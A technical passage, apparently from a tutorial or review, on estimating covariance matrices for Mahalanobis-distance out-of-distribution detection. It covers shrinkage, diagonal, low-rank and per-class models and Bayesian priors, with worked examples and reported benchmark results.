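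The Marchenko–Pastur law also gives the separation that remains when the covariance is estimated. The table shows it as a share of the separation the true covariance would achieve, assuming that the mean shifts in a random direction and the features' true covariance is the identity.

| Strength $\rho$ | $\gamma = 0.4$ | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 2$ | $\gamma = 12.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pseudo-inverse if $n < d$) | 0.77 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
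| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Even mild shrinkage removes the collapse at $n = d$. Shrinkage has an unfair advantage in this table, however, because its target is the true covariance matrix, so every entry would be 1 with $\rho = 1$.

Shrinkage remains common in new detectors. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) uses a shared covariance to detect unfamiliar objects within an image. It applies Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage on the grounds that the raw estimate is poorly conditioned, meaning that its largest eigenvalue is far larger than its smallest.

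### Choosing the strength from the data

Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A Well-Conditioned Estimator for Large-Dimensional Covariance Matrices*, look for the $\rho$ that brings the matrix as close as possible to the true $\Sigma$ on average. They measure closeness by the sum of squared errors over all entries, written $\|\cdot\|^2$. Let $\bar\lambda$ be the true average eigenvalue. Since $\hat\Sigma$ is right on average, the expected error splits into two parts:

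$$E\left\|(1-\rho)\hat\Sigma + \rho\bar\lambda I - \Sigma\right\|^2 = (1-\rho)^2 e^2 + \rho^2 a^2,$$

where $e^2 = E\|\hat\Sigma - \Sigma\|^2$ is the sampling error and $a^2 = \|\Sigma - \bar\lambda I\|^2$ measures how far the true covariance is from a multiple of the identity. The minimum lies at

$$\rho^* = \frac{e^2}{e^2 + a^2}.$$

So scarce data call for strong shrinkage, and so do true eigenvalues that are nearly equal.

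Neither $e^2$ nor $a^2$ is known, but the data contain estimates of what the formula needs. The distance $\|\hat\Sigma - mI\|^2$ estimates the denominator. For the numerator, write $x_i$ for the deviation of training point $i$ from its mean. The covariance estimate is the average of the $n$ matrices $x_i x_i^\top$, so their scatter around that average, divided by $n$, estimates its sampling error:

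$$\hat e^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n \left\|x_i x_i^\top - \hat\Sigma\right\|^2.$$

If the ratio comes out above 1, the rule sets $\rho = 1$.

Four points in two dimensions are enough to see it work. Let the deviations be $(3,1)$, $(3,-1)$, $(-3,1)$ and $(-3,-1)$.

1. The estimated covariance is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, and $m = 5$.
2. Each matrix $x_i x_i^\top$ has the same diagonal, plus two off-diagonal entries of $3$ or $-3$. Its squared difference from the average is $9 + 9 = 18$.
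3. The sampling error is $\hat e^2 = 4 \times 18/16 = 4.5$.
4. The squared distance from the target is $\|\hat\Sigma - 5I\|^2 = 16 + 16 = 32$.
5. The strength is $4.5/32 \approx 0.14$, and the eigenvalues 9 and 1 become 8.44 and 1.56.

Before shrinkage, an input that deviates by $(8,0)$ scores 7.1 and one that deviates by $(0,3)$ scores 9. After shrinkage, they score 7.6 and 5.8, so their order reverses. With eight points in the same pattern, the shrinkage strength would fall by half.

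Oracle-approximating shrinkage uses the same target but assumes that the features are Gaussian. The sampling error then follows from the covariance alone, as $e^2 = [\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2) + (\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2]/n$, and there is no need to estimate it from the scatter of individual points. Solving for a strength consistent with its own estimate of $\Sigma$ gives

$$\rho = \frac{(1-2/d)\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma^2) + (\operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma)^2}{(n+1-2/d)\left[\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma^2) - (\operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma)^2/d\right]},$$

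again with a cap at 1. For the four points it gives 0.78, more than five times the Ledoit–Wolf value. Four points at the corners of a rectangle are much more regular than four Gaussian draws, and the Ledoit–Wolf rule takes that regularity at face value. When samples are few and the features really are Gaussian, the Gaussian formula is steadier. If the features have heavy tails, it understates the sampling error and shrinks too little.

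### Few-shot tests on text

Talur and colleagues compared several of these estimators on the same features. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on five or ten examples per class and took features from its last hidden layer. They computed the distance score with the pseudo-inverse, with a fixed shrinkage strength of 0.1, with the Ledoit–Wolf strength, and with a diagonal matrix that keeps only the feature variances. They repeated everything 20 times with new training examples.

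Their SNIPS dataset has seven types of request to a voice assistant. In each run, they drew five as the known classes and used the other two as OOD. "Coarse ROSTD" merges the 12 ROSTD classes into three. The table's last column gives the energy score, which uses only the classifier's raw outputs and needs no covariance. The values are AUROC, in order of sample size.

| Data, examples per class | $n$ | Pseudo-inverse | Diagonal | Shrinkage 0.1 | Ledoit–Wolf | Energy |
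|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse ROSTD, 5 | 15 | 0.714 | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.934 |
| SNIPS, 5 | 25 | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.889 |
| Coarse ROSTD, 10 | 30 | 0.872 | 0.960 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.954 |
| SNIPS, 10 | 50 | 0.853 | 0.906 | 0.907 | 0.907 | 0.898 |
| ROSTD, 5 | 60 | 0.851 | 0.939 | 0.944 | 0.943 | 0.939 |
| ROSTD, 10 | 120 | 0.944 | 0.968 | 0.974 | 0.973 | 0.970 |
| CLINC150, 5 | 750 | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.950 |
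| CLINC150, 10 | 1,500 | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.960 | 0.960 |

Shrinkage gains 24 points with 15 samples, 14 with 25 and nothing with 1,500. It also makes results more consistent across runs, reducing the reported spread on five-example SNIPS from 9.5 points to 3.3. The small gain on CLINC150 with 750 samples is the exception to the theory noted earlier.

On five-example ROSTD, shrinkage achieves about two thirds of the AUROC gain that comes from estimating the covariance on 30,000 requests. It reaches 0.944 using only the 60 requests, compared with 0.989 for the covariance from 30,000. Full training on all 30,000 requests gives 0.998.

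The choice among the remedies hardly matters here. Results with a fixed shrinkage strength of 0.1 and with the Ledoit–Wolf strength never differ by more than about a tenth of a point. This is probably because, as in the calculation for 60 examples, most of the score comes from directions outside the span, which all have the same eigenvalue $\rho m$, so changing $\rho$ mainly rescales every score. The diagonal matrix has no zero eigenvalues as long as every feature varies, and 60 points are enough to estimate each variance to within about 18%.

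Talur and colleagues emphasise that the corrected distance beats the other detectors on three of the four datasets. With five examples per class, however, its lead over the energy score on those three is only 0.5 to 1.5 points, while results vary by about 3 points between runs. On CLINC150, the energy score matches or slightly beats it. A better covariance estimate therefore raises the distance score from clearly the worst method to about the same level as scores that don't use a covariance.

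### What a diagonal matrix leaves out

A diagonal covariance matrix has only 768 variances to estimate instead of 295,296 distinct entries, but it discards any information in the correlations between features. Inputs $A$ and $B$ in the earlier example, which differed only in whether they followed the correlation between the two features, would both score 8.

Ignoring correlations between features can make image anomalies much harder to detect. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (Rippel, Mertens and Merhof, 2020) tested this on defects in the 15 kinds of objects and textures in the MVTec dataset. It extracted features from defect-free photographs using EfficientNet-B4, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, without fine-tuning, and fitted one Gaussian per category with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. At the best-performing layer, which has 272 features, the full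 covariance gave an AUROC of 0.967, compared with 0.851 for a diagonal covariance and 0.829 for Euclidean distance.

MVTec has between 60 and 391 training images per category, so $\gamma$ at this layer runs from about 0.7 to 4.5. Rippel and colleagues split those images into five folds, which raises it somewhat. Even with so little data, using correlations added 12 points. In the text experiments $\gamma$ was mostly between 6 and 51, which makes correlations much harder to estimate. On CLINC150 with 1,500 samples, where $\gamma$ falls to 0.5, the diagonal matrix is the weakest of the distance scores, though by less than half a point. The networks and tasks also differ, so $\gamma$ is probably only part of the explanation.

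### Is shrinkage necessary?

Rippel and colleagues argue that the raw covariance becomes unstable as soon as $d/n$ is not negligible, and they use shrinkage throughout. They show that a shrunken full matrix beats a diagonal one, but their main experiments include no comparison without shrinkage, so they don't test whether shrinkage itself helps.

In *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2021) ran the same method on 73 detection tasks and remarked that shrinkage had "limited impact on the overall performance". They give no figures for this, but we can calculate $\gamma$ from the training sets they list. The table gives $\gamma$ for the 272-feature EfficientNet layer and the 2,048-feature last layer of a ResNet-101.

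| Training set | $n$ | $\gamma$, 272 features | $\gamma$, 2,048 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec, one category | 60–391 | 0.7–4.5 | 5–34 |
| CIFAR-100, one group of classes | 2,500 | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, one class | 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-10, all classes | 50,000 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| Chest X-rays | 85,524 | 0.003 | 0.02 |

Only the 15 MVTec tasks have fewer than 2,500 images. The other 58 dominate any overall average, and most of them have ample data for the smaller layers. The benefit could therefore be large on MVTec but limited overall, so the two papers need not disagree. But the ratio of features to images does not fully explain the limited overall benefit. The 20 tasks with 2,500 images have a ratio of 0.82 at the last ResNet layer, and at that ratio the raw inverse should lose more than half of its separation. Adding up the scores of several layers may reduce this loss,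 since the earlier layers have fewer features. A breakdown by task would resolve this.

Rippel and colleagues also tried generating more images, computing the covariance from 100 rounds of randomly altered copies of each training set. The AUROC for the sum over all layers rose from 0.948 to 0.952. Altered copies are far from independent samples, so this is a weak test of what more real photographs would do.

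### Low-rank models and truncation

Between a full matrix and a diagonal one lies the low-rank-plus-diagonal model,

$$\Sigma = WW^\top + \Psi,$$

where $W$ has $r$ columns and $\Psi$ is diagonal. It assumes that $r$ common factors produce all the correlations, and that whatever remains is independent from feature to feature. With 768 features and 20 factors, it needs about 16,000 numbers, around a twentieth of the full matrix. If all entries of $\Psi$ equal the same $\sigma^2$, the score takes a familiar form:

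$$D^2(z) = \sum_{i \le r} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i > r} y_i^2.$$

This is a Mahalanobis distance in the widest $r$ directions plus a scaled reconstruction error. Shrinkage with very few samples gives nearly the same formula. The drawbacks are that someone must choose $r$ and that the model uses one variance for all the narrow directions, even when their variances differ.

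In *ReMaD*, Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) go further and drop the narrow directions, which deletes the second sum. They keep the widest directions that together hold 99% of the variance, or 95% if the eigenvalue at the 95% mark exceeds 1% of the largest. They tested this on three CLIP-type image networks without fine-tuning and four familiar datasets, including microscope images of breast tumours. The truncated distance beat both the full Mahalanobis distance and the ordinary distance in 22 of 24 comparisons, with results averaged separately over near-OOD and far-OOD sets.

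Most of these gains are below 0.01 AUROC. The large ones come from ImageNet, where far-OOD AUROC rose from 0.774 to 0.825, from 0.856 to 0.905 and from 0.828 to 0.906. ImageNet has over a million training images for at most 768 features, so truncation can't have helped there by making up for scarce data. Bolluyt and Comaniciu leave few-shot use to future work.

On MVTec, truncation hurts detection. When Rippel and colleagues removed the narrowest directions, which held 1% of the variance, the AUROC at the best layer fell from 0.967 to 0.934. When they kept only the narrowest directions, up to 1% of the variance, it was 0.961. Doorenbos and colleagues found the same pattern in four further tests. When they added directions starting from the narrowest, detection levelled off once the included directions held as little as 3% of the variance; when they started from the widest, it took more than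 80%. They interpret the narrow directions as properties that all training images share, so that a violation is informative. Truncating to reduce the amount of data needed can therefore hurt detection if the expected anomalies violate such properties.

### A closer covariance estimate can be a worse detector

The Ledoit–Wolf rule minimises squared error in the covariance matrix, but the score uses the inverse, where errors in small eigenvalues matter most. In the earlier three-direction example, the harmless errors in the two larger eigenvalues add 2,500 to the squared error. The error in the smallest eigenvalue adds only 0.00008, yet it reversed the order of $P$ and $Q$.

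A larger example shows how this can affect shrinkage. It has 768 Gaussian features, half with variance 1 and half with variance 0.01, and 1,920 samples, so $\gamma = 0.4$. The shrinkage strength that minimises squared error is 0.29, which raises the small eigenvalues from around 0.01 to about 0.15. The table gives the separation as a share of the separation achievable with the true covariance.

| Direction of the shift | No shrinkage | Strength 0.29 |
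|---|---|---|
| Variance 1 | 0.77 | 1.32 |
| Variance 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.06 |

The shrunken matrix is the better estimate by the criterion that shrinkage optimizes. It is also better at detecting shifts along high-variance directions, where it outperforms even the true covariance because it gives low-variance directions less weight. It is nearly useless for detecting shifts along low-variance directions.

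At the best layer for MVTec, an average of 16 of the 272 feature directions together held at most 0.01% of the variance, and these narrow directions alone gave an AUROC of 0.896. Shrinking the full covariance matrix with a strength of just 1% would raise their eigenvalues nearly sevenfold. Rippel and colleagues improved their all-layer result from 0.948 to 0.956 by removing the wide directions before fitting the Gaussian. This may be because shrinkage then pulls the small eigenvalues toward their own average, which distorts them less. They did not test this explanation.

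Nonlinear shrinkage avoids part of the problem by correcting each eigenvalue separately. Let $\hat u_i$ be an estimated eigen-direction with estimated eigenvalue $\ell_i$. The ideal replacement for $\ell_i$ is $\hat u_i^\top \Sigma\, \hat u_i$, the true variance along the estimated direction. When $d$ and $n$ are both large and $\gamma < 1$, random-matrix theory gives this value without knowledge of $\Sigma$:

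$$\hat u_i^\top \Sigma\, \hat u_i \approx \frac{\ell_i}{\left|1 - \gamma - \gamma\, \ell_i\, g(\ell_i)\right|^2}, \qquad g(\ell) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0^+} \frac{1}{d}\sum_j \frac{1}{\ell_j - \ell - i\epsilon}.$$

In the sum, $i$ is the imaginary unit, and $d$ goes to infinity before $\epsilon$ goes to zero. The complex number $g(\ell)$ depends on how the other estimated eigenvalues are spread around $\ell$. For features with identity covariance, the formula maps every eigenvalue back to 1. In the example with two groups of variances, it would leave one group near 1 and the other slightly above 0.01, whereas linear shrinkage pulls both towards 0.5.

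Nonlinear shrinkage requires a more delicate calculation. A finite sample has only $d$ separate eigenvalues, so one has to smooth them to obtain $g$, and when $n < d$ the zero eigenvalues need a separate formula. Nonlinear shrinkage also does not correct errors in the estimated eigenvectors. Talur and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

One can also aim at detection directly. Suppose the score is $\sum_i a_i\,(\hat u_i^\top(z-\mu))^2$ with weights $a_i$ still to choose. Let $\tau_i$ be the true variance along $\hat u_i$ and $s_i$ the expected squared shift of OOD inputs along it. If we ignore correlations between the estimated directions, the separation is

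$$\frac{\sum_i a_i s_i}{\sqrt{2\sum_i a_i^2 \tau_i^2}}, \qquad \text{which is largest for } a_i \propto \frac{s_i}{\tau_i^2}.$$

The Mahalanobis weights $1/\tau_i$ are best when the squared shifts $s_i$ are proportional to the variances $\tau_i$, meaning that OOD inputs move by the same number of standard deviations in every direction. If squared shifts grow with the square of the variance, equal weights are best, which gives the ordinary distance. If shifts are the same size in every direction, the best weights favor low-variance directions even more than Mahalanobis does. No covariance estimator can show which case applies, because $s_i$ depends on the OOD inputs. Robinson and Latimer's work on shrinkage for Hotelling's $T^2$ takes this more direct approach by designing the correction for a test of means.

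Balachandran tested different strengths of blending the covariance of his 77 measurements into a multiple of the identity. His standard detector uses the Ledoit–Wolf method to set the blending strength. Removing the covariance entirely beat Ledoit–Wolf in four of the six settings, with AUROCs of 0.908 against 0.868, 0.996 against 0.980, 0.953 against 0.936, and 0.907 against 0.838. In the other two, Ledoit–Wolf was within 0.001 of the best result. No intermediate strength was clearly best in any setting, so searching for one would not have helped.

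Some of these settings use text models, but he varied the strength only for the 77 measurements, not for the hidden states themselves. He also cites a 2025 position paper by Li and colleagues, which reports that moving the covariance towards the identity improves detection at ImageNet scale. With that much data, as with truncation, the improvement must come from something other than making up for a shortage of samples.

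## Should all classes share one covariance matrix?

With $d = 768$ features, a covariance matrix has $d(d+1)/2 = 295{,}296$ distinct entries, so separate matrices for ImageNet's 1,000 classes have about 295 million in total. The 1.28 million training images provide about 980 million feature values, or roughly three per entry for separate matrices and 3,300 for a shared one. The smallest classes have 732 images, fewer than there are features, so their covariance matrices can't be inverted.

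Sharing one matrix is still the usual choice. *MM++* (2026), for example, pools all classes into one matrix at every layer it uses, then applies Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. But the shared matrix is an average of the class matrices, so if the classes differ in shape, it may not fit any of them.

### Two classes with different spread

Suppose two equally common classes have uncorrelated features and means that are far apart. Every feature has variance 0.9 in the tight class and 1.1 in the wide class, so the shared matrix is the identity. The table gives the share of familiar inputs that score above the 95% chi-squared threshold.

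| Features | Tight class | Wide class |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| 768 | below 0.01% | 59% |

The mismatch hardly matters with two features, but with 768 the small errors add up in the same direction. Inputs from the tight class score 691 on average, and inputs from the wide class average 845, which is above the threshold of 834.

Raising the threshold to about 900 brings the overall false-alarm rate back to 5%, but almost all of the false alarms now come from the wide class, where the detector rejects 10% of inputs. The detector also misses too many OOD inputs near the tight class. If OOD inputs have that class's covariance but a shifted mean, the mean must shift by about 14.5 before the detector flags half of them. With the tight class's own matrix and the usual threshold, a shift of 7.7 would be enough.

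### The extra term that separate matrices need

Separate matrices make the distances to different classes hard to compare, because each distance has its own scale. Ahuja and colleagues therefore use the full log density of each class. Without its constants, and with the sign set so that larger means more unusual, this gives

$$L_k(z) = D_k^2(z) + \log|\Sigma_k|.$$

In the 768-feature example, an input from the tight class has an average squared distance of 768 to its own mean. Its squared distance to the wide class averages $628 + \Delta^2/1.1$, where $\Delta$ is the ordinary distance between the two means. The wide class is therefore usually "nearer" unless the means are more than 12.4 apart. The determinant term more than offsets the wide class's smaller distance by adding 154 to that class relative to the tight one.

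However, the determinant does not equalise the false-alarm rates. Familiar inputs have an average $L_k$ of 687 in the tight class and 841 in the wide one, so a common threshold again flags mostly inputs from the wide class. One fix is to choose the class with $L_k$ and then compare that class's $D_k^2$ with the chi-squared distribution.

Ahuja and colleagues argue that the link between softmax and a shared covariance can apply only to the last layer. They compared using a separate covariance matrix for each class with using one shared matrix, at three layers of networks trained on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, after reducing the features to the directions that hold 99.5% of the variance. Separate matrices raised the AUROC by an average of 1.5 points at the layer nearest the output, and by 6.0 and 9.0 points at the two earlier layers. These averages include tests on adversarial images.

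For a DenseNet with SVHN as OOD data, replacing the shared matrix with a separate one for each class raised the AUROC at the innermost of the three layers from 0.511 to 0.781. At the outermost layer, the shared matrix was slightly better (0.772 against 0.752). The conditions in these experiments favoured separate matrices, because there were only ten classes, each with thousands of images, and the number of features had been reduced.

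### Four distances on CIFAR

Maciejewski and colleagues compared four versions of the distance on real features: Euclidean distance, a diagonal matrix for each class, one shared full matrix, and a full matrix for each class. They used a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169 trained on CIFAR-100. With SVHN as OOD data, the two networks gave contrasting results. Each cell shows AUROC, then FPR95.

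| Network and training set | Euclidean | Diagonal | Shared | Per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 0.930 / 45% | 0.866 / 86% | 0.911 / 46% | 0.893 / 59% |
| DenseNet-169, CIFAR-100 | 0.752 / 88% | 0.859 / 63% | 0.818 / 71% | 0.813 / 81% |

Euclidean distance is best in the first row and worst in the second, and the diagonal matrix does the reverse. The shared matrix has a slightly higher AUROC than the per-class matrices in both rows. When the other CIFAR dataset is the OOD data, however, its AUROC is lower than theirs, at 0.782 against 0.859 with the ResNet and 0.657 against 0.694 with the DenseNet. Euclidean distance has a higher AUROC than either on that data. Maciejewski and colleagues conclude that no version is always best.

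Sampling error alone can't explain this pattern. On CIFAR-100, the classes have far too few images for the per-class matrices to be invertible, so if all classes had the same covariance, a shared matrix should do clearly better. Yet it does worse in one of the two DenseNet comparisons. The per-class version might also have done better with the determinant term, which the distance used leaves out. But the results come from one trained network per dataset, so small differences are weak evidence.

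They also compared how far test and training images lie from their class. Averaged over the CIFAR-10 classes, Welch's statistic for this gap was 40 with per-class matrices and about 9 with either the shared matrix or Euclidean distance, which uses no covariance estimate. So the network itself must place its training images closer to their class means than new images, and a better covariance estimate would not remove that part of the gap.

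### Do ImageNet classes really differ in shape?

Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, tested this on the features of a vision transformer. They kept 128 principal components to save computation, estimated a covariance matrix for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and measured the difference between every pair of matrices by

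$$F(\hat\Sigma_j, \hat\Sigma_k) = \sqrt{\sum_i (\log r_i)^2},$$

where the $r_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\hat\Sigma_j^{-1}\hat\Sigma_k$. They are the ratios of the two classes' variances along axes on which neither class has correlations. If the two matrices are the same, every ratio is 1 and $F$ is 0.

Even if two classes had the same covariance matrix, their estimates would differ because of sampling error. With 128 features and about 1,280 images per class, this error alone would give an $F$ of around 5, according to random-matrix theory. Linderman and colleagues therefore also simulated 1,000 covariance estimates, assuming Gaussian features and the same covariance for all classes. The distances between real classes were systematically larger than those between the simulated matrices.

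This is good evidence against a common Gaussian, but slightly weaker evidence that the covariances differ. Heavy-tailed features make covariance estimates vary more than Gaussian theory predicts, so they would increase $F$ even if every class had the same true covariance.

A class with an unusually large variance along one axis tends to have large variances along nearly all the others too, which makes it more plausible that the differences between classes are real. The classes seem to differ largely in overall spread, as in the two-class example. Differences in the length of feature vectors, which *Mahalanobis++* identifies as a sign of misfit, might contribute to this.

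### The relative distance as odds of a new class

To allow different matrices without estimating each from scratch, Linderman and colleagues start from a Dirichlet process mixture, a Bayesian model of clusters in which a new point can always come from a cluster nobody has seen before. The odds that an input belongs to a known class are

$$\frac{P(\text{known} \mid z)}{P(\text{new} \mid z)} = \frac{\sum_k n_k\, p_k(z)}{\alpha\, p_0(z)}.$$

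Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples in class $k$, and $p_k$ is the density the model predicts for that class from those examples. The density $p_0$ is the prediction for a class with no examples yet, averaged over the prior on means and covariances. The constant $\alpha$ acts like a number of imaginary examples from unseen classes.

Suppose all classes have the covariance $\Sigma$, and their means follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $B$. With many examples, $p_k$ is close to the Gaussian of class $k$. A new class adds its uncertain mean to the usual spread, so $p_0$ is a Gaussian with covariance $B + \Sigma$. If we take $B$ to be the covariance of the known class means, then $B + \Sigma$ is the total covariance $\Sigma_0$. For classes with $n_c$ examples each, the log-odds become

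$$\log\frac{P(\text{known}\mid z)}{P(\text{new}\mid z)} \approx -\tfrac12 R(z) + \tfrac12\log\frac{|\Sigma_0|}{|\Sigma|} + \log\frac{n_c}{\alpha}.$$

Only the first term depends on the input. Here $R$ is the relative distance from *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, and an increase of 20 in $R$ makes a known class about 22,000 times less likely relative to a new one. The approximation replaces the sum over classes with its largest term, which can change the log-odds by at most $\log K$, or 6.9 for 1,000 classes.

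The theorem of Linderman and colleagues uses $\Sigma_0$ itself as the covariance of the class means, so the spread within classes enters $p_0$ twice. They prove that the result still matches the relative distance up to a constant, with high probability and to within $\log K$ plus a small error, under these conditions:

- The classes have equal size and a common covariance, the data have no heavy tails, and the class means follow a Gaussian.
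- Each class has many examples.
- The variance within classes is a tiny share of the total variance in every direction. The proof needs this share to be below roughly $1/d$.

The last condition can't hold for CIFAR-10, because the class means differ in only nine dimensions and all the variance in the others is within classes. Yet the two scores' AUROCs on CIFAR are within 0.0001 of each other, probably because Linderman and colleagues used the covariance of the class means there, and the calculation above doesn't need the condition in that case. On ImageNet they used the total covariance, and the AUROCs differ slightly more (0.793 against 0.800 on near-OOD data).

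Under this interpretation, the relative distance also assumes that the means of unseen classes scatter in the same way as those of the known ones. This seems reasonable for a new species of bird among animal photographs, but it is harder to defend for close-ups of textures.

### A prior between separate and shared matrices

The hierarchical model of Linderman and colleagues gives each class its own covariance $\Sigma_k$ but assumes that these matrices vary around the shared one. They use an inverse Wishart distribution, a standard prior for covariance matrices, with mean $\Sigma$ and a strength $\nu_0 > d + 1$. If we write $q = \nu_0 - d - 1$, the estimate for a class with $n_k$ examples is, apart from a correction for its uncertain mean,

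$$E[\Sigma_k \mid \text{data}] \approx \frac{q\,\hat\Sigma + n_k \hat\Sigma_k}{q + n_k}.$$

The prior therefore counts as $q$ additional examples with the shared covariance. As $\nu_0$ grows, every class's covariance matrix moves towards the shared one, and as $q$ approaches zero the matrices become separate. The suggested starting point for $\nu_0$ is the average number of examples per class. For ImageNet this gives $q \approx 512$ and puts about 29% of the weight on the shared matrix.

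From there, an iterative algorithm adjusts $\nu_0$ to maximise the probability of the training features, usually in about ten rounds. It needs no OOD data. Because each class's covariance remains uncertain, the predicted densities are Student's t distributions, which have heavier tails than Gaussians.

They also tried two models with fewer parameters per class. The diagonal model first transforms the features so that, on average, they are uncorrelated within classes, then fits only variances, with a separate prior strength for each axis. The coupled diagonal model adds a scale factor for each class that raises or lowers all its expected variances together, to capture the pattern they saw in ImageNet.

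In simulations with two features, ten classes and 20 examples per class, the hierarchical models beat the relative distance when the class covariances differed strongly. Completely separate matrices matched the hierarchical models only when each class had enough examples. Results on real features were more mixed. The table gives AUROC for near-OOD and far-OOD data.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
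|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | 0.854 / 0.902 | 0.589 / 0.693 | 0.790 / 0.926 |
| Relative distance | 0.898 / 0.924 | 0.802 / 0.830 | 0.800 / 0.926 |
| Mixture, shared matrix | 0.898 / 0.924 | 0.802 / 0.830 | 0.793 / 0.927 |
| Mixture, full class matrices | 0.906 / 0.935 | 0.792 / 0.812 | 0.707 / 0.863 |
| Mixture, diagonal | 0.891 / 0.909 | 0.792 / 0.829 | 0.806 / 0.909 |
| Mixture, coupled diagonal | 0.883 / 0.907 | 0.781 / 0.793 | 0.810 / 0.907 |

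On CIFAR-10, the full model improves on the relative distance by 0.008 for near-OOD data and 0.011 for far-OOD data. These gains are small but larger than the variation of 0.002 to 0.003 between three training runs. On ImageNet, the same model loses more than nine points on near-OOD data.

The coupled diagonal model has the best near-OOD result on ImageNet but scores two points lower than the relative distance on far-OOD data. Its near-OOD lead is fragile. Almost all of it comes from one of the two OOD sets, SSB-hard (0.745 against 0.728), while the two methods are nearly equal on the other, NINCO (0.875 against 0.873). The lead also depends on the initial transformation, since the coupled model's near-OOD AUROC is below that of the relative distance with either raw features (0.795) or ordinary principal components (0.792).

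### Why did the full model fail on ImageNet?

Linderman and colleagues blame overfitting. The full model fits a 768 by 768 covariance matrix for each class, and when a class has fewer images than features, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. They also suspect that a single prior strength $\nu_0$ is too crude for so many dimensions, since the classes may differ a lot along some axes and hardly at all along others.

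To test this, they reduced the ImageNet features to different numbers of principal components. The full model's OOD detection stopped improving at about 128 dimensions, while the diagonal models did much better, especially on near-OOD data. They suggest trying a low-rank-plus-diagonal covariance for each class as a compromise.

The number of samples per feature can't be the whole explanation, though. CIFAR-100 has 500 images per class for 512 features, a lower ratio than ImageNet's 1,280 images for 768 features. Yet the full model scores only one point below the relative distance on CIFAR-100's near-OOD data. The fitted prior may have been stronger there and kept the class matrices closer to the shared one.

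The full model also differs from the others in its prior for the class means. It assumes that the covariance of the means is the within-class covariance multiplied by a single ratio. The diagonal models fit a separate ratio for each axis, and the shared-matrix model gives the means their own covariance. Because of its assumption, the full model's background does not cancel the class distance in directions where the class means coincide, whereas the background in the relative distance does. Using the same prior for the means in every model would separate this effect from overfitting.

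### Regularised discriminant analysis

The same compromise is much older than neural OOD detection. Friedman (1988), in *Regularized Discriminant Analysis*, wanted to classify inputs with few training examples. His method first blends each class matrix with the shared one:

$$\hat\Sigma_k(\beta) = \frac{(1-\beta)\,n_k\hat\Sigma_k + \beta\, n\hat\Sigma}{(1-\beta)\,n_k + \beta\, n}.$$

It then shrinks the result towards a multiple of the identity with a strength $\rho$. Dividing the numerator and denominator by $1-\beta$ gives exactly the estimate from the hierarchical prior, with $q = \beta n/(1-\beta)$. When there are many classes, even a small $\beta$ can weight the shared matrix heavily. With 1,000 classes of equal size, $\beta = 0.01$ puts 91% of the weight on it.

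Three of the four distances that Maciejewski and colleagues compared are extreme cases of this method. Setting both strengths to zero ($\beta = \rho = 0$) gives a separate matrix for each class, $\beta = 1$ with $\rho = 0$ gives one shared matrix, and $\beta = \rho = 1$ gives Euclidean distance. The remaining extreme, $\beta = 0$ with $\rho = 1$, divides the squared Euclidean distance to each class by that class's average variance.

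Friedman chooses $\beta$ and $\rho$ by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each pair of values, he classifies every training point with a model fitted to the other points, and he keeps the pair with the fewest errors. In one simulation he drew 40 training points from three Gaussian classes with different means and very different covariances. The table gives the share of new points that each method misclassified.

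| Features | Separate | Shared | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6% | 17% | 7% |
| 10 | 28% | 20% | 7% |
| 20 | 35% | 28% | 6% |
| 40 | 28% | 54% | 7% |

With ten features and about 13 points per class, a shared covariance matrix works better than separate ones, even though the assumption that all classes have the same covariance is badly wrong. This is because sharing removes more sampling error than the error that assumption adds. With 40 features, as many as there are training points, the shared matrix fails too.

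In another simulation, the classes had covariances of $I$, $2I$ and $3I$, so the covariances differed only in overall spread. With ten features, the error rate was 53% with separate matrices, 32% with a shared matrix and 13% with the blend. Cross-validation chose values that averaged 0.06 for $\beta$ and 0.88 for $\rho$, which is close to using a single variance for each class.

Friedman's method requires a lot of computation when there are many features, because it must decompose a full matrix for every class. Ramey, Stein and colleagues (2016), in *High-Dimensional Regularized Discriminant Analysis*, call it impractical for high-dimensional data and propose a version whose matrix operations grow only linearly with the number of features. Their version also lets every training point contribute to every class's covariance.

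### Choosing with familiar data only

Classification error is a poor guide to OOD detection, although it is convenient because it needs no OOD examples. Linderman and colleagues report each model's accuracy on familiar test images. Picking the most accurate of the shared, full, diagonal and coupled models for each dataset would have given the best AUROC in only one of six tests, far-OOD detection on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies differ by less than 0.3 points, so they hardly distinguish the models.

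A more suitable criterion for choosing $\beta$, $\rho$ or $\nu_0$ is the average log density of familiar inputs not used to fit the covariance. It penalises a matrix that is too wide or too narrow, even when every input stays closest to the right class. As with shrinkage, detection can still get worse as the fit to familiar inputs improves.

To check whether sharing a matrix causes problems, one can also average the shared-matrix scores of held-out familiar inputs within each class and divide by $d$. If the results are close, the classes have similar overall spread. If they range from 0.9 to 1.1, a common threshold will treat the classes very differently, as in the 768-feature example.

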